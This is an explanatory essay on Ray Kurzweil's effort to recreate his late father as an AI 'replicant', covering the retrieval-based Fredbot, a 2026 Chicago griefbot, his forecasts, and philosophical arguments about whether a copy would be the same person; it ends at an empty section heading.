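# Ray Kurzweil's plan to recreate dead people as AI "replicants"

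## From Fredric Kurzweil's papers to a chatbot, 1970 to 2023

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist born in 1948, believes that artificial intelligence can recreate a dead person from the writings and recordings they left behind and the memories of people who knew them. He calls such a recreation a "replicant", a word from the film *Blade Runner*, and also uses the term for copies of living people. He most wants to recreate his father, Fredric, a Viennese musician who died in 1970. From 2016 onward, Kurzweil and his daughter Amy, a cartoonist for *The New Yorker*, built a much simpler first version, a text chatbot nicknamed Fredbot.

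Chatbots like this, which imitate a dead person, usually for the bereaved, are now called griefbots (also deadbots or deathbots). Kendra Pierre-Louis, presenting Scientific American's *How AI Is Transforming the Grieving Process*, described growing numbers of people using AI tools to have one last conversation with someone they had lost. Kurzweil's project is older than most of these products and considerably more ambitious.

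Kurzweil became known for his work in pattern recognition, the part of computing that gets machines to classify data. He led development of the first program that could read printed text in any ordinary typeface, and he turned it into a machine that read books aloud to blind people. In the 1980s, with the singer Stevie Wonder as adviser, he built a synthesizer that imitated orchestral instruments, Kushner recounted in *When Humans & Machines Merge* (2009), a *Rolling Stone* profile. Google hired him at the end of 2012 to work on machine learning and language. In *At 76, Ray Kurzweil, the man who wants to live forever* (2024), he told Levy that he had started a research group there called Descartes and come to supervise around 40 people, but now advised the company on AI instead.

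Ray Kurzweil is best known for predicting that computers will reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and that what he calls the Singularity will occur in 2045. He has held to the 2029 date since 1999, though he told Levy that a few abilities, such as writing poetry as well as the best human poets, might slip to 2032. That forecast once struck many people as far too early, but Levy commented that it now looks conventional, if not conservative. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil writes that at the Singularity people will merge with AI by adding layers of virtual neurons, which run on remote computers, to their brains.

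### Fredric Kurzweil and the boxes

Fredric Kurzweil was a conductor, pianist and music teacher. In 1937 an American philanthropist, Gertrude Sumner Ely, heard him perform in Vienna and told him to write to her if he ever needed anything. After the Nazis annexed Austria the next year, Fredric, who was Jewish, wrote to her, and she sponsored his American visa. Amy Kurzweil said in NPR's *Using AI, cartoonist Amy Kurzweil connects with deceased grandfather in 'Artificial'* (October 2023) that she grew up hearing this story of a man whose music had saved his life.

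In New York, Fredric composed, directed choral groups and gave his son piano lessons from the age of six. He told Ray that Ray would one day make music with computers. Heart disease made Fredric an invalid in his last years. Ray, still a student, had earned $100,000 by selling a program that matched high school pupils with colleges, and most of the money went on his father's medical bills. Fredric died of a heart attack in 1970, at 58, when Ray was 22.

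Ray kept nearly everything of his father's. He told Kushner that he had 50 boxes of letters, music and bills, along with a doctoral thesis, and called his father "a pack rat like me". Ashlee Vance, writing in *Bloomberg Businessweek* in December 2012, described a storage locker with family photographs and even utility bills. Amy also found financial ledgers, which she thinks Fredric kept meticulously because money was a constant strain. She also explained the volume of papers by the history of Jews in Vienna, who had to stand in line with documents proving what they did or didn't own before they could leave, so their survival depended on keeping records.

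Kurzweil describes the loss in computing terms. He told Kushner that a person is "a mind file" and that nobody has a backup. This is the pattern view of identity, which holds that a person is a pattern of information, so anything that continues the pattern is that person. On this view the boxes are a partial backup, which explains why he would keep his father's electricity bills for decades.

### The plan of 2009 to 2012

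In the plan Kurzweil described to Kushner in 2009, a future AI would take in the documents and send nanobots, robots about the size of a cell, into the grave to collect bone or teeth and extract DNA. More nanobots would enter the brains of Kurzweil and anyone else who still remembered Fredric, and read their memories of him. Kushner suggests these might include a piggyback ride to a grocery store and the day the acceptance letter from MIT arrived. The AI would then use the documents, DNA and memories to build a new Fredric, who might be anything from an avatar in virtual reality to a working robot. Kurzweil conceded that the result might not be the father he mourned, but thought it worth doing anyway.

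Kurzweil gave journalists plainer versions of the plan in 2012. Vance described a computer that would take in the contents of the locker and produce a virtual rendering of Fredric, and PBS NewsHour's *Ray Kurzweil on Bringing Back the Dead and a Viewer Question* (2012) similarly describes an avatar made with AI from a lifetime of data and mementos. Kurzweil accepted that one could call this a replica and deny that it was his father. But in an ABC News interview reprinted in 33rd Square's *Ray Kurzweil Talks To ABC News About Resurrection* (2012), he said there was a good argument that the avatar would be "more like my father than my father would be" if Fredric had survived. Presumably he meant that Fredric, by then about a hundred years old, would have changed a great deal from the man his son remembered.

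Some of the plan was feasible as early as 2009. Anyone could scan the papers, and software of the kind Kurzweil had pioneered could turn the typed pages into searchable text, though a person still had to read the old handwriting. Laboratories could recover DNA from bones far older than Fredric's. Sequencing a whole genome was expensive then, but Kurzweil estimates that the cost has fallen by about 99.997 percent since 2005.

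The DNA from Fredric's grave is probably the least useful of Kurzweil's sources for a recreation that mostly talks. A genome might help someone guess at a face or build for the robot, but it holds no record of what Fredric thought about Brahms or of anything he lived through. Identical twins share a genome but have separate memories.

The nanobots did not exist in 2009 and do not exist now. In a 2022 Lex Fridman Podcast interview, *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil described nanotechnology as something "we actually haven't experienced yet" and said that existing brain implants were too slow for what he has in mind. He expects better connections in the 2030s. Nobody today can read one person's recollections of another out of a living brain. Kurzweil could instead write down what he remembers and put it in the boxes. This needs no new science, but it would miss whatever he has forgotten or can't express.

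The largest change since 2009 is in the software that would assemble a replicant. Large language models can now routinely take in a man's letters and hold a fluent conversation in his manner, which no program could do then. Fredbot dates from the years in between.

### Building Fredbot

According to NPR, Kurzweil began the project in 2016, when his group at Google was also working on chatbots. Engadget's *Google and Ray Kurzweil are making chatbots together* (2016) reported that one of them was called Danielle, after the heroine of a novel he had not yet published. He suggested that other people could create bots like Danielle by supplying a large enough sample of their writing, and that the program would take on their "style, personality, and ideas", as quoted in Futurism's *Google is Making an Artificial Intelligence Capable of Human-Level Speech*. He had a large sample of his father's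 writing in the storage unit.

Most of the work was clerical. Amy gathered and digitised thousands of documents, many handwritten, as the reviewer Rachel Kolb noted in Stanford Magazine's *Hello Again* (2024). They included lecture notes, love letters, writings on music and letters asking for jobs. Amy could not read some of the handwriting at first, but she learned to and typed it in.

The family has not opened the finished program to the public. A user types a question into a web page and gets back a passage from the papers. In an exchange from Amy's memoir that NPR printed, she asked what her grandfather loved most about music. The program returned a sentence describing melody as "the element which makes the most direct appeal" and "what is generally remembered – whistled and hummed".

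The reply is impressive, but it is a general remark about what listeners retain, of the kind a teacher might put in a lecture. Fredric does not say in it that he loves melody, or that he loves it more than harmony or rhythm. That idea comes from Amy's question, and readers combine it with his reply without noticing.

Ray said on the podcast that he had not expected much from the program, because so many of the papers dealt with where a choir should sit and how to pay for it, but its answers surprised him. When he asked who the most interesting composer was, the program named Brahms and commented on the importance of music education. When he asked about the meaning of life, it answered "love". He found these exchanges more interesting than his conversations with Fredric had been, since Fredric tended to be preoccupied with day-to-day practical matters.

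Ray told NPR that the technology "seemed like talking to him" and gave answers "something similar to what I remember he would have said". He was describing how the program felt to use. NPR explained that it works by responding with relevant lines from the archive, all of which Fredric wrote. The two accounts are compatible, but a reader who had only Ray's would probably imagine a machine composing new speech in Fredric's voice. Kolb's review describes Fredbot in that way, as a chatbot that "will write in the voice of his father".

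In *Simulation = Memory + Emotion*, a conversation with her father that she recorded while still working on the memoir, Amy said that the bot searches the documents, returns passages from them and "does not create new language". She had typed in many of the documents herself, so she was unusually well placed to recognise lines from them. Her account is about as conclusive as any evidence could be without the code.

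### Choosing a line and composing one

Fredbot is a retrieval system, a program that answers a question by finding and returning an existing passage from an archive. The alternative is a generative model, which composes new text and can imitate a particular person's style.

Kurzweil says the retrieval software came from his own group at Google. On the podcast he described a public tool that could search 200,000 books for the sentence that best answered a question, and said he had used it to search a single "book" containing everything his father had written. The description fits Talk to Books, which Kurzweil and Bernstein announced in *Introducing Semantic Experiences with Talk to Books and Semantris* (2018), although they put the number of books at over 100,000. Amy also counts "many Google engineers" among the people behind the bot.

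Talk to Books came out two years after the Fredbot project began, so either the digitising came first or Kurzweil had an earlier internal version. No one seems to have published a technical description of Fredbot, so the exact model it used is unknown. It was probably a close relative of Talk to Books, because the account of the man who built Fredbot and the way the program behaves both support this.

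Talk to Books turned every sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that marks a point in a space of many dimensions, and searched by comparing vectors rather than matching keywords. Google's engineers had trained the underlying models on a billion pairs of sentences resembling conversation, so that a question and a good reply to it would land close together even if they shared no words. *Universal Sentence Encoder* (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018), which Kurzweil co-authored, describes a model of this kind that gives each sentence 512 numbers and measures how close two sentences are by the angle between their vectors.

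This simplified example represents each sentence with an invented vector of two numbers. It illustrates the general method, since Fredbot's own design is not public. Suppose a question has the vector (0.8, 0.6) and the archive contains three lines. All the vectors have length 1, so multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products gives the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows.

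| Stored line | Vector | Score against the question | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 | about 16° |
| B | (1, 0) | 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 | about 37° |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | about 53° |

Line A has the highest score, so the program returns it word for word. Cer and colleagues also divide the angle by 180° and subtract the result from 1. This changes the scores to about 0.91, 0.80 and 0.70 but not their order.

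A question on something the archive doesn't cover might have the vector (−0.8, −0.6). The cosines are then −0.96, −0.8 and −0.6. All three lines are bad matches, but a simple system will return C, which has the highest score, unless the builder has set a minimum. The user may then see a real sentence of Fredric's presented as the answer to a question he never considered. This kind of retrieval guarantees that Fredric wrote the words, but not that he would have given them as his answer. Even a high score doesn't guarantee that the reply makes sense, and Kurzweil and Bernstein warned that their tool could take a well-matched sentence out of context.

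A generative model writes a reply one word fragment at a time, calculating which fragment is likely to come next, instead of choosing from a stock of finished replies. Given a sample of someone's letters, it is more likely to produce replies that reflect that person's vocabulary and opinions. In Kurzweil and Kurzweil, Ray mentions GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as a program that could emulate a particular person in this way.

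His Google group had already tried both approaches on dead writers. Pickett, Tar and Strope (2016), in *On the Personalities of Dead Authors*, trained a neural network on books by a thousand authors to judge whether one line followed another. Random guessing would be wrong half the time. Given some preceding sentences for context, the network was wrong 12.8% of the time, and 11.1% when it also had a label for the author. Training gave each author a vector of 300 numbers. When the researchers gave the system a multiple-choice personality test, it chose "a private person" with Shakespeare's vector and "an outgoing person" with Mark Twain's. The researchers could also generate new replies by connecting the vectors to a generative model. They said they could not claim the real authors would have answered this way, and that the words of a playwright's characters are a doubtful guide to the playwright.

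The choice greatly affects the conversation Kurzweil wants to have with his father. Kushner asked him what he would say first if the resurrection worked. After a long silence, Kurzweil began telling Fredric, as if he were present, that he really had gone on to make musical sound by computer, as they had once discussed. The synthesizer dates from the 1980s, more than a decade after Fredric's death, so his papers cannot mention it. Fredbot could only return an older remark on a related subject. A generative model would produce a reaction, perhaps a moving one, but nobody could check whether Fredric would have reacted that way.

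Amy ran into the same problem in her memoir. After years of reading her grandfather's writing, she sometimes made up lines for him, and she compared herself to an algorithm as she did it. The living people in her books can read the pages and object, but Fredric, she pointed out to her father, could not correct her book or a program that took liberties with his language.

### What the program lacks, and Amy Kurzweil's verdict

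Fredbot remains a text program because the family has not found a recording of Fredric speaking, while newer services such as HereAfter AI let customers hear the dead person. It also has no music, though recordings of some of Fredric's performances are online. That is a serious gap in a portrait of Fredric, whom Amy described to NPR as quite shy, with an extroverted side that came out when he performed. Ray remembers him the same way. Fredbot uses only the documents from the 2009 plan, not Fredric's DNA or anyone's memories, except that Ray judges from memory whether an answer sounds right. That is the idea behind the "Fredric Kurzweil Turing test" he later proposed.

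The documents are patchy despite the 50 boxes. Ray said on the podcast that Fredric had no word processor and "didn't actually write that much". Amy said the archive contains a lot but is also missing a lot.

Her account of the project is *Artificial: A Love Story* (2023), a 368-page graphic memoir that took her seven years. In it she redraws many pages of Fredric's papers by hand, and her drawings of the same thing always differ slightly. She told NPR that a chatbot made from archival documents seemed like science fiction when she started. By the time the book appeared, the year after ChatGPT's release, she considered the technology "outdated". She still got a lot out of using Fredbot and called it "a reflection of him", but said it was not much like talking with him in person.

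She was blunter a few months later, in The Rumpus' *AI as Memoir*. People who heard about the project early on tended to object that the bot wasn't really her grandfather. "Of course, it's not really him," she said, and she did not think the family was claiming otherwise. She had come to see Fredbot as a memoir of Fredric written jointly by Fredric himself, Ray, the engineers and her. That seems a fair description of a retrieval system, since Fredric wrote the sentences but other people saved them, typed them up and built the software that selects which one appears.

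Amy's interviewer called the bot predictable and a bit boring. Amy replied that it had been "surprising but not endless" because the material was limited, and she thought a far larger archive might one day seem infinite to anyone using it. Her father, Ray, is convinced that technology will eventually record every aspect of experience, including smells and what happens in a person's gut. But Amy suspects that some of what a body knows can't be put into words or data, though she also said it was important to admit that nobody knows.

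Amy Kurzweil is a better source on her grandfather's papers, which she knows as well as anyone alive, than on the chatbot's software. She told The Rumpus that she never had much direct access to the bot, and that she understood the theory behind it but not exactly what the engineers had done with her transcriptions. Even so, she was still presenting the project to audiences in January 2025, when Zomorodi, Monteleone and Meshkinpour featured it in *How one artist used AI to preserve her grandfather's legacy*, a segment of NPR's *TED Radio Hour*.

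By then Ray had moved on to a chatbot of himself. The version Amy described in 2024 used his books to answer people's questions. She thought it gave them his official writing self and little more. She said she had not tried it "because he's right there."

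## The replicant proposal and its forecasts, 2022 to 2026

Kurzweil's chatbot of himself is part of a larger proposal, in which people alive today can prepare to be recreated. He discussed it on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2022. His 2024 book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, has a chapter called "Who Am I?", and the publisher asks in its summary who people will become "if our minds can be stored and duplicated".

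Kurzweil bases his dates on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that computing gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He calculates that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the book as in 2005. That is a doubling roughly every 16 months. He told Fridman that he took up forecasting to time his own products. He built a program that reads print in the 1970s because it needed little computation, but left speech recognition until the 1980s because it needed more. He applies the same reasoning to language models, saying that GPT-3 was feasible in 2020 but its predecessor, GPT-2, "didn't work".

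This is a reasonable way to guess when software will be good enough to imitate someone, but it is much less help with the information about the person that a replicant also needs. The enormous growth in computing power since 1970 has not added to the letters Fredric left.

### Text, voice, image and body

The simplest replicant converses in writing. It needs a sample of the person's words and a large language model. Kurzweil told Fridman in 2022 that both already existed, that "you can recreate them now", and that the result would be "just like them". This may be less of a factual claim than it sounds, because earlier in the interview he explained that he talks about future inventions in the present tense to give himself and his colleagues confidence.

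He also acknowledged that a model of the time could work out how many legs ten elephants have and then fail to understand the same question about eleven. Current models don't have this problem. He expected a language model to pass a serious Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by talking to it, in 2029. His version lasts for hours and uses a judge who knows what computers can and can't do. If the same standard applies to replicants, his dates are 2022 for one that writes like a particular person and 2029 for one that can withstand long questioning.

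Recreating a person's voice and moving image requires recordings and photographs. Fridman asked whether there would be avatars that copied people's behaviour and appearance increasingly well, including dead people's. Kurzweil said yes, but that "we need some information about them". He gave no separate date for this stage. Voice-cloning software usually reduces a recording to numbers that describe how the speaker sounds, then generates new speech to match, so a few minutes of audio can be enough. The family has no recording of Fredric talking, so his replicant's face could be ready before its voice, and somebody would have to guess how he sounded.

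When Kurzweil discussed replicants with Fridman, he gave no date for a physical body like the working robot in his 2009 plan. A body would matter a great deal to anyone who wanted to hug their father, but it would give the replicant almost no new information, because a robot would draw on the same files as a chatbot.

Kurzweil expects the files to improve. He thinks nanobots will link brains to computers in the 2030s, and that they would also "collect a lot of data", which would make a later reconstruction more complete. Even if he is right about the date, this will mainly benefit people who are alive in the 2030s. For Fredric, the nanobots could only add other people's memories of him, as in the 2009 plan. Ray will be in his eighties for most of that decade.

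### A replicant of himself

In a 2024 interview with the British newspaper the *Observer*, Kurzweil said he intended to create a replicant of himself and thought everyone would have that option in the late 2020s. He mentioned the chatbot of his father as an early example and said using it was "a little bit" like talking to him. This was more guarded than some of his earlier descriptions.

Kurzweil's main plan for survival is to stay alive, not to be recreated as a replicant. His fallback is to have his body frozen after death. Faruque (2025), who studies Kurzweil's ideas alongside Islamic philosophy in *Immortality through AI?*, likewise describes a vision centred on technology that lets people overcome their biological limits.

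Staying alive depends on what Kurzweil calls longevity escape velocity, the point at which medical progress adds more than a year to his life expectancy every year. If a man can expect to live ten more years, and new treatments add 1.2 years over the next year, he ends that year with 10.2 left. As long as that continues, his remaining life expectancy keeps growing, though an accident could still kill him. Kurzweil told Fridman that he hoped to get there by the end of the 2020s, with the most diligent people benefiting first. He had told relatives who were almost 100 that researchers were working as fast as they could, but he didn't know if it would be in time.

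Kurzweil is in a far better position to leave a good replicant than his father, Fredric, was. He has written or co-written ten books and given many hours of recorded interviews, so his voice and image would be easy to reproduce. While he is alive, he can also correct a draft by replacing answers he would never give, which nobody can do for Fredric. The replicant's main weakness would probably be the official manner that his daughter noticed in the chatbot made from his books. More interviews would add more of that manner, so a replicant for his family would need the things he says at home.

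### Rights, obligations and several Rays

Fridman pressed Kurzweil on how people would live with replicants, and Kurzweil answered most of the legal questions with more questions. Fridman suggested that a replicant should probably have the same rights as the original. Kurzweil replied that it would not necessarily have them, and asked whether a replicant of a dead person would take on that person's obligations and agreements. Fridman proposed laws that would require this. Kurzweil pointed out that someone could make a replicant and not bother "getting their rights". When Fridman said that this would be illegal, Kurzweil replied that it was "not so easy", because the original rights may belong to one person and not to a whole group of copies. Fridman thought at least one copy should hold the rights and the others might share them, but Kurzweil never said which rule he would choose.

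Fridman and Kurzweil seem to use "rights" in different senses. Fridman means the legal standing of a human being. Kurzweil's remark about not getting someone's rights sounds more like a reference to permission to make the replicant at all, as when a film studio licenses a novel.

The problems he raised are real under either meaning. When someone dies, the estate normally pays the debts and the heirs take what is left. A replicant with all of Fredric's rights and obligations might own the 50 boxes that his son has kept since 1970 and owe money on any bills he left unpaid. Fridman's idea of sharing would work tolerably well for a bank account, but it is hard to see how it would work for a vote or a marriage.

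Kurzweil also left open what people would owe the replicant itself. He believes that a machine that validly passed the Turing test would be conscious, though he calls this a philosophical belief that nobody can prove. When Fridman asked about the ethics of turning off such a machine, Kurzweil said that a computer program differs from a human because its owner can switch it off, keep a copy and recreate it later. The owner could even erase its memory and have it "go over again". He didn't say whether erasing a conscious replicant's memory would be acceptable. That seems to me the harder case, since switching off a program with a good backup might not harm it, while erasing its memory plainly would.

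Kurzweil was much more definite about copies of himself. Fridman asked how he would feel if a stranger downloaded a copy of him for five dollars and made it his best friend without Kurzweil knowing. Kurzweil replied, "Doesn't strike me as a problem." Fridman admitted that he would worry about a copy of himself outdoing him and taking over his friends. Kurzweil said he would feel proud of a successful replicant because it was based on him, and he accepted Fridman's comparison with having children. He had not yet asked his wife what she thought about there being several copies of him.

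Kurzweil also said that the people who loved the original decide whether a replicant works. If they reject it, "it's not gonna work very well". A few minutes earlier, he had proposed the Fredric Kurzweil Turing test and immediately named its flaw, that the judges' memories are imperfect too. Fridman suggested that accuracy might matter less than making Kurzweil feel a certain way. Kurzweil agreed that this would be the goal and said "we definitely can do that". He later added that a replicant and its family should love each other, and that there wouldn't be much point otherwise.

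This test is easier in one respect, because a replicant could make many factual mistakes and still pass if the family felt they had him back. It is harder in another, because the replicant must also love them in return. A program can do that only if it is able to feel love, which the family's reaction can't establish. The test also has no result when relatives disagree, or when the user never knew the original, like Fridman's stranger with five dollars.

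### A talking likeness in Chicago

In September 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported on a son whose AI version of his father went well beyond Fredbot, under the headline "A Dead Father Is Reincarnated With AI". *Afraid of the Big Bad AI?* (Crosby, 2026) summarised the story for the Jewish World Review. The father, a former marketer and entertainment producer in Chicago, had died four years earlier and left five filing cabinets of work documents and notes, about 17,500 pages. His son loaded them into Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and used saved voicemails to make it sound like his father. Friends helped design its personality, and the work took six months.

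The son also combined a 3D-printed model of his father's head with a television screen and an angled mirror to make a three-dimensional image that looked like a hologram. When he unveiled it at a technology event in Chicago, people queued to ask it questions.

Komando.com's *Son used AI to reincarnate his deceased father* (November 2026) is very likely about the same project. It names the son as Brian Dema, mentions handwritten journals as well as voicemails, and puts the cost at over $150,000.

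| | Fredbot | The Chicago likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Thousands of papers, many handwritten | About 17,500 pages, plus voicemails |
| Method | Searches the papers and returns a passage | Composes a new answer with Claude |
| Output | Text on a web page | Speech from a hologram-like figure |
| Known users | The Kurzweil family | The son and visitors to a public event |

The two methods may be more alike than they appear in the table. At 300 words a page, 17,500 pages come to more than five million words, which is probably too much for Claude to reread before every reply. Builders usually solve this by having a program find the pages that best match the question, much as Fredbot does, and pass them to the language model, which uses them to write an answer. If the Chicago likeness works this way, it is roughly Fredbot with a language model added to write the answers.

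The generative model lets the likeness of the Chicago father advise his son about a problem that arose last week, but, as is usual with such models, nobody can check the advice against the real man. Crosby reports that the likeness declined to answer when it lacked the information, a safeguard that a simple retrieval system may not have.

People who had known the father found the likeness more extroverted and less humorous than he was. The son missed his distinctive laugh. The missing humour and laugh look a lot like gaps in the material, since work documents don't contain many jokes and people seldom laugh when they leave a voicemail. The extroversion may come from Claude, since companies train chatbots to be friendly and forthcoming. That would be a serious problem for a replicant of someone as shy as Fredric Kurzweil.

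The son said it was "not my dad" but that its advice could still feel good. That is a partial success by the standard Kurzweil gave Fridman. Crosby dislikes the project and wrote that the story "creeped me out", so he had little reason to exaggerate the likeness.

Of Kurzweil's stages, the Chicago likeness has reached voice and moving image. It converses, sounds something like the man and has a face. The printed head is part of the display and doesn't count as a body.

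### The forecast at the end of 2026

Kurzweil forecast that everyone will have the option of creating a replicant in the late 2020s, which leaves about three years for the forecast to come true. How close it is to coming true depends on what he meant by a replicant.

If Kurzweil meant a program that talks like a particular person, his forecast is already close to correct. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* reported in July 2026 that startups were making simulations of the dead from emails, photos and voice recordings. Living people can also use the technology. Landymore (2026), in *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself*, described a mother who gave an AI her personality and values so that her 15-year-old son could ask it for advice while she was away. Her clone is closer to Kurzweil's plan for himself than any griefbot is. Its great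 advantage over griefbots is that her son can check its answers with her when she gets home.

If he meant a replicant that the family would accept as the person, six months of work and probably more than $150,000 have not produced one. I expect the price to drop quickly. A Claude subscription costs very little by comparison, so much of the money presumably went on the display and people's time. Better models may also correct the replicant's excessive cheerfulness. It's less clear that they can reproduce a laugh that nobody recorded, and "everyone" can't include the many people who left only a few photographs and a signature.

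Kurzweil told Fridman that people who really miss someone would love to get something back, "even if it isn't perfect", and that this longing would drive the technology. He said his wife would like her father back and doesn't care who has rights to what. He also said he knows people who still want someone back 40 years after the death.

Most Canadians, however, say they would not turn to a griefbot to heal the pain of losing their partner, according to a survey reported in Beauchemin (2026), *AI ghosts are a ‘tool of our age’*. People are often wrong about what they would do in grief, and the question was about a partner, whereas Kurzweil wants to recreate his father, who died when Kurzweil was 22. Still, the survey is better evidence about the general public than Kurzweil's conversations with people who already long for someone. The startups don't need most people to want a replicant, because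 a minority of the bereaved would be a very large market. But the survey suggests that many people who have the option by 2029 will not use it.

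## Whether a replicant would be the dead person

In 2012, Paul Solman of PBS NewsHour asked whether an avatar of Fredric would actually be Kurzweil's father. He also asked whether the avatar would be conscious, and whether it would count as a person if a stranger couldn't tell it from a human.

A replicant might resemble Fredric, it might be conscious, and it might be Fredric, but showing one of these doesn't show the others. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), the philosopher Chalmers imagined a twin who matched him molecule for molecule. The twin would behave like him and have the same kind of experiences, but if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead. Identity doesn't require much resemblance either, since a man with advanced dementia is still the man his wife married, even though he may act nothing like he did then.

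Kurzweil told ABC News that the avatar would be more like his father, Fredric, than Fredric would be if he were still alive. This is a claim about resemblance rather than identity, because nothing could be more Fredric than Fredric himself. Kurzweil gives his views on identity in his books.

### The pattern view

Kurzweil starts from the fact that the body keeps replacing its material. He set out the argument in a short essay, *Who am I?* (2002), and expanded it in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Most cells last only weeks. Neurons last much longer, but Kurzweil says they replace all their molecules within a month. He overstates this a little, since neurons keep most of their DNA for life. He says the protein filaments in a neuron's branches last only about forty seconds. He concludes that a person can't be a particular collection of atoms, because only the way the atoms are organised lasts.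 He compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream.

Kurzweil then raises a problem for his own view by imagining that technicians scan him in his sleep and build a perfect copy, Ray 2. In the morning they tell him that he has a more durable body, so they won't need the old one. Kurzweil writes that he "may beg to differ". Ray 2 has all his memories, but has his own experiences from the moment he is created, and the original Ray might not know that Ray 2 exists. Kurzweil concludes that Ray 2 is someone else, and that destroying the original would be the end of Ray even if nobody noticed.

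In a second thought experiment, surgeons replace a small part of Kurzweil's brain with an artificial part that does the same job. Deaf people with cochlear implants have had something similar done, and nobody thinks it turned them into other people. The surgeons then replace the remaining parts one by one until nothing biological is left. An old Ray and a new Ray never existed side by side, so Ray seems to have survived. But the result is just like Ray 2, except that no original is left.

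Kurzweil has drawn different conclusions from this over the years. In the 2002 essay, he reasoned that gradual replacement must also be the end of him, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that his body replaces itself all the time. In 2005 he left the puzzle unsolved but said he still believed that "I am principally a pattern that persists in time". He was more comfortable with the puzzle in *How to Create a Mind*, excerpted in Kurzweil (2012), *This is your brain on neural implants*. There he wrote that the copy is conscious but is a different person, that the patient is still the same person after surgeons replace the brain bit by bit, and that the two are "entirely equivalent".

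If the copy and the patient are equivalent but only the patient is the original person, the difference must be in their histories. The patient's pattern continued without a break, while the copy's started somewhere else. Kurzweil's considered view therefore seems to be that a person is a *continuing* pattern. The looser view that any complete instance of the pattern is the person would make Ray 2 the same person as Ray, which Kurzweil denies.

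### From replacing a brain to rebuilding one

A replicant would not be Fredric on either version. The stricter version requires his pattern to have continued, and it stopped in 1970. The looser version requires the whole pattern, and Kurzweil said in 2002 that an attempt that missed some of the details "would not constitute a proper copy".

Kurzweil's remarks on cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died, give even less reason to think a replicant would be the dead person. In 2005 he wrote that many of the proposed methods of revival would essentially rebuild the frozen person out of new materials, and that the result would be someone else, "Ray 2". A well-preserved frozen brain might hold far more of a person than 50 boxes of papers, so if a man rebuilt from his own brain is someone else, it's hard to see how a man rebuilt from his papers could be the original. By the same reasoning,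 Kurzweil's fallback plan of having his own body frozen might not bring him back unless doctors can revive the brain he already has.

Chalmers makes the best case that if people can survive gradual replacement of their brains, they can also survive being rebuilt. In his example, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. If Dave survives each step, the fully artificial Dave at the end is still Dave. The same work could be done in hours, then minutes, then seconds. Going faster doesn't become fatal at any obvious point, so perhaps Dave would also survive if a machine replaced his whole brain at once. And if he can survive that, a delay between scanning the brain and switching on the copy might not matter either.

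Chalmers is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual replacement but unsure about instant replacement, which he says he would hesitate to try. Someone who rejects the argument can say that the intermediate stages preserve a person's identity, much as a ship stays the same ship when sailors replace its planks one by one, while a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship. Philosophers are divided even about perfect duplicates. In a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers that Chalmers cites, 38 percent accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter that remakes them out of new matter, and 31 percent towards the view that the person dies.

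Even if every step of the argument works, it covers only a delayed copy made from a complete scan. Each step assumes that the new parts do exactly what the old ones did. In one method Chalmers describes, a tiny device attaches to a neuron, learns how it behaves and then takes its place. That can't be done for Fredric, who has no neurons left. Using the contents of a storage locker instead of a scan loses most of the information that the earlier steps preserved, so it isn't just another small step in the series.

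### The Fredric Kurzweil Turing test

In an ordinary Turing test, the judge can compare a machine with a human who is answering the same questions. Fredric is dead, so in the Fredric Kurzweil Turing test Ray has to compare the replicant with memories that are at least 56 years old and, as he conceded on the Lex Fridman Podcast, imperfect.

The plan to use Ray's memories as material makes this worse. If engineers build the replicant partly from his memories and then ask him whether it seems right, he will be checking it against those same memories, so any mistake in them would count in the replicant's favour. Someone whose memories the engineers hadn't used, such as a former pupil of Fredric's, would be a fairer judge, though few of them can still be alive.

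The family could run a better test that doesn't rely on anyone's memory. They could keep some of Fredric's letters out of the archive, give the replicant the letters he was replying to, and compare its replies with his. This would only measure how well the replicant imitates his letters, but it could show that the replicant was wrong even when Ray felt it was right.

Passing either test would be evidence that the replicant resembled Fredric, but it wouldn't show that Fredric had come back. Kurzweil himself said in 2002 and 2005 that Ray 2 could pass a "Ray Kurzweil" Turing test, and he still concluded that Ray 2 was someone else.

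### More than one Fredric

Levy told Kurzweil in 2024 that he found the idea of more than one of himself disturbing. Kurzweil answered that a replicant is "just a copy" of the real person and asked what was wrong with having one. Levy pictured several copies racing home to have dinner with the same spouse. Kurzweil said there would be issues to deal with and that he didn't have all the answers.

A logical problem underlies the one about dinner. If copy A and copy B are both Levy, then A and B must be the same person. But A can be eating dinner while B is stuck in traffic, so they are not the same person. At most one of them can be Levy, and if they are equally good copies, there is no reason to pick one over the other.

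Some philosophers hold that a person survives as the later being most closely related to them, provided that the relation is close enough. Since Fredric is dead, there is no living original to be a closer candidate, so a single, very good replicant might be Fredric on this view. But if Ray then started a second replicant from the same files, both would be equally closely related to Fredric, and the first would presumably stop being him even though nothing had happened to it. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable for anyone's survival to depend on outside facts like this.

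A better reply comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, whose 1984 book *Reasons and Persons* strongly influenced Chalmers's discussion. In one thought experiment, surgeons separate the two halves of a brain and put each into a new body, and both work well. Neither of the resulting people is identical to the original, because they are not identical to each other. Yet it would be odd to call this as bad as death, since the original might have counted as surviving if only one half had been transplanted. Parfit concluded that what matters is a special relation to later people, largely psychological continuity, rather than identity. The original can have this relation to both people.

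This is probably the best defence of replicants in general, and it would let Kurzweil stop worrying about which Ray is the real one. It is weaker in Fredric's case. A person who comes out of Parfit's operation remembers their childhood, while a replicant with Fredric's letters on file knows about his escape from Vienna in roughly the way a biographer does. If psychological continuity comes in degrees, one could say that a small part of what mattered about Fredric survives in the replicant, but in that sense a small part already survives in the boxes and in Ray.

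### Behaviour, being and consciousness

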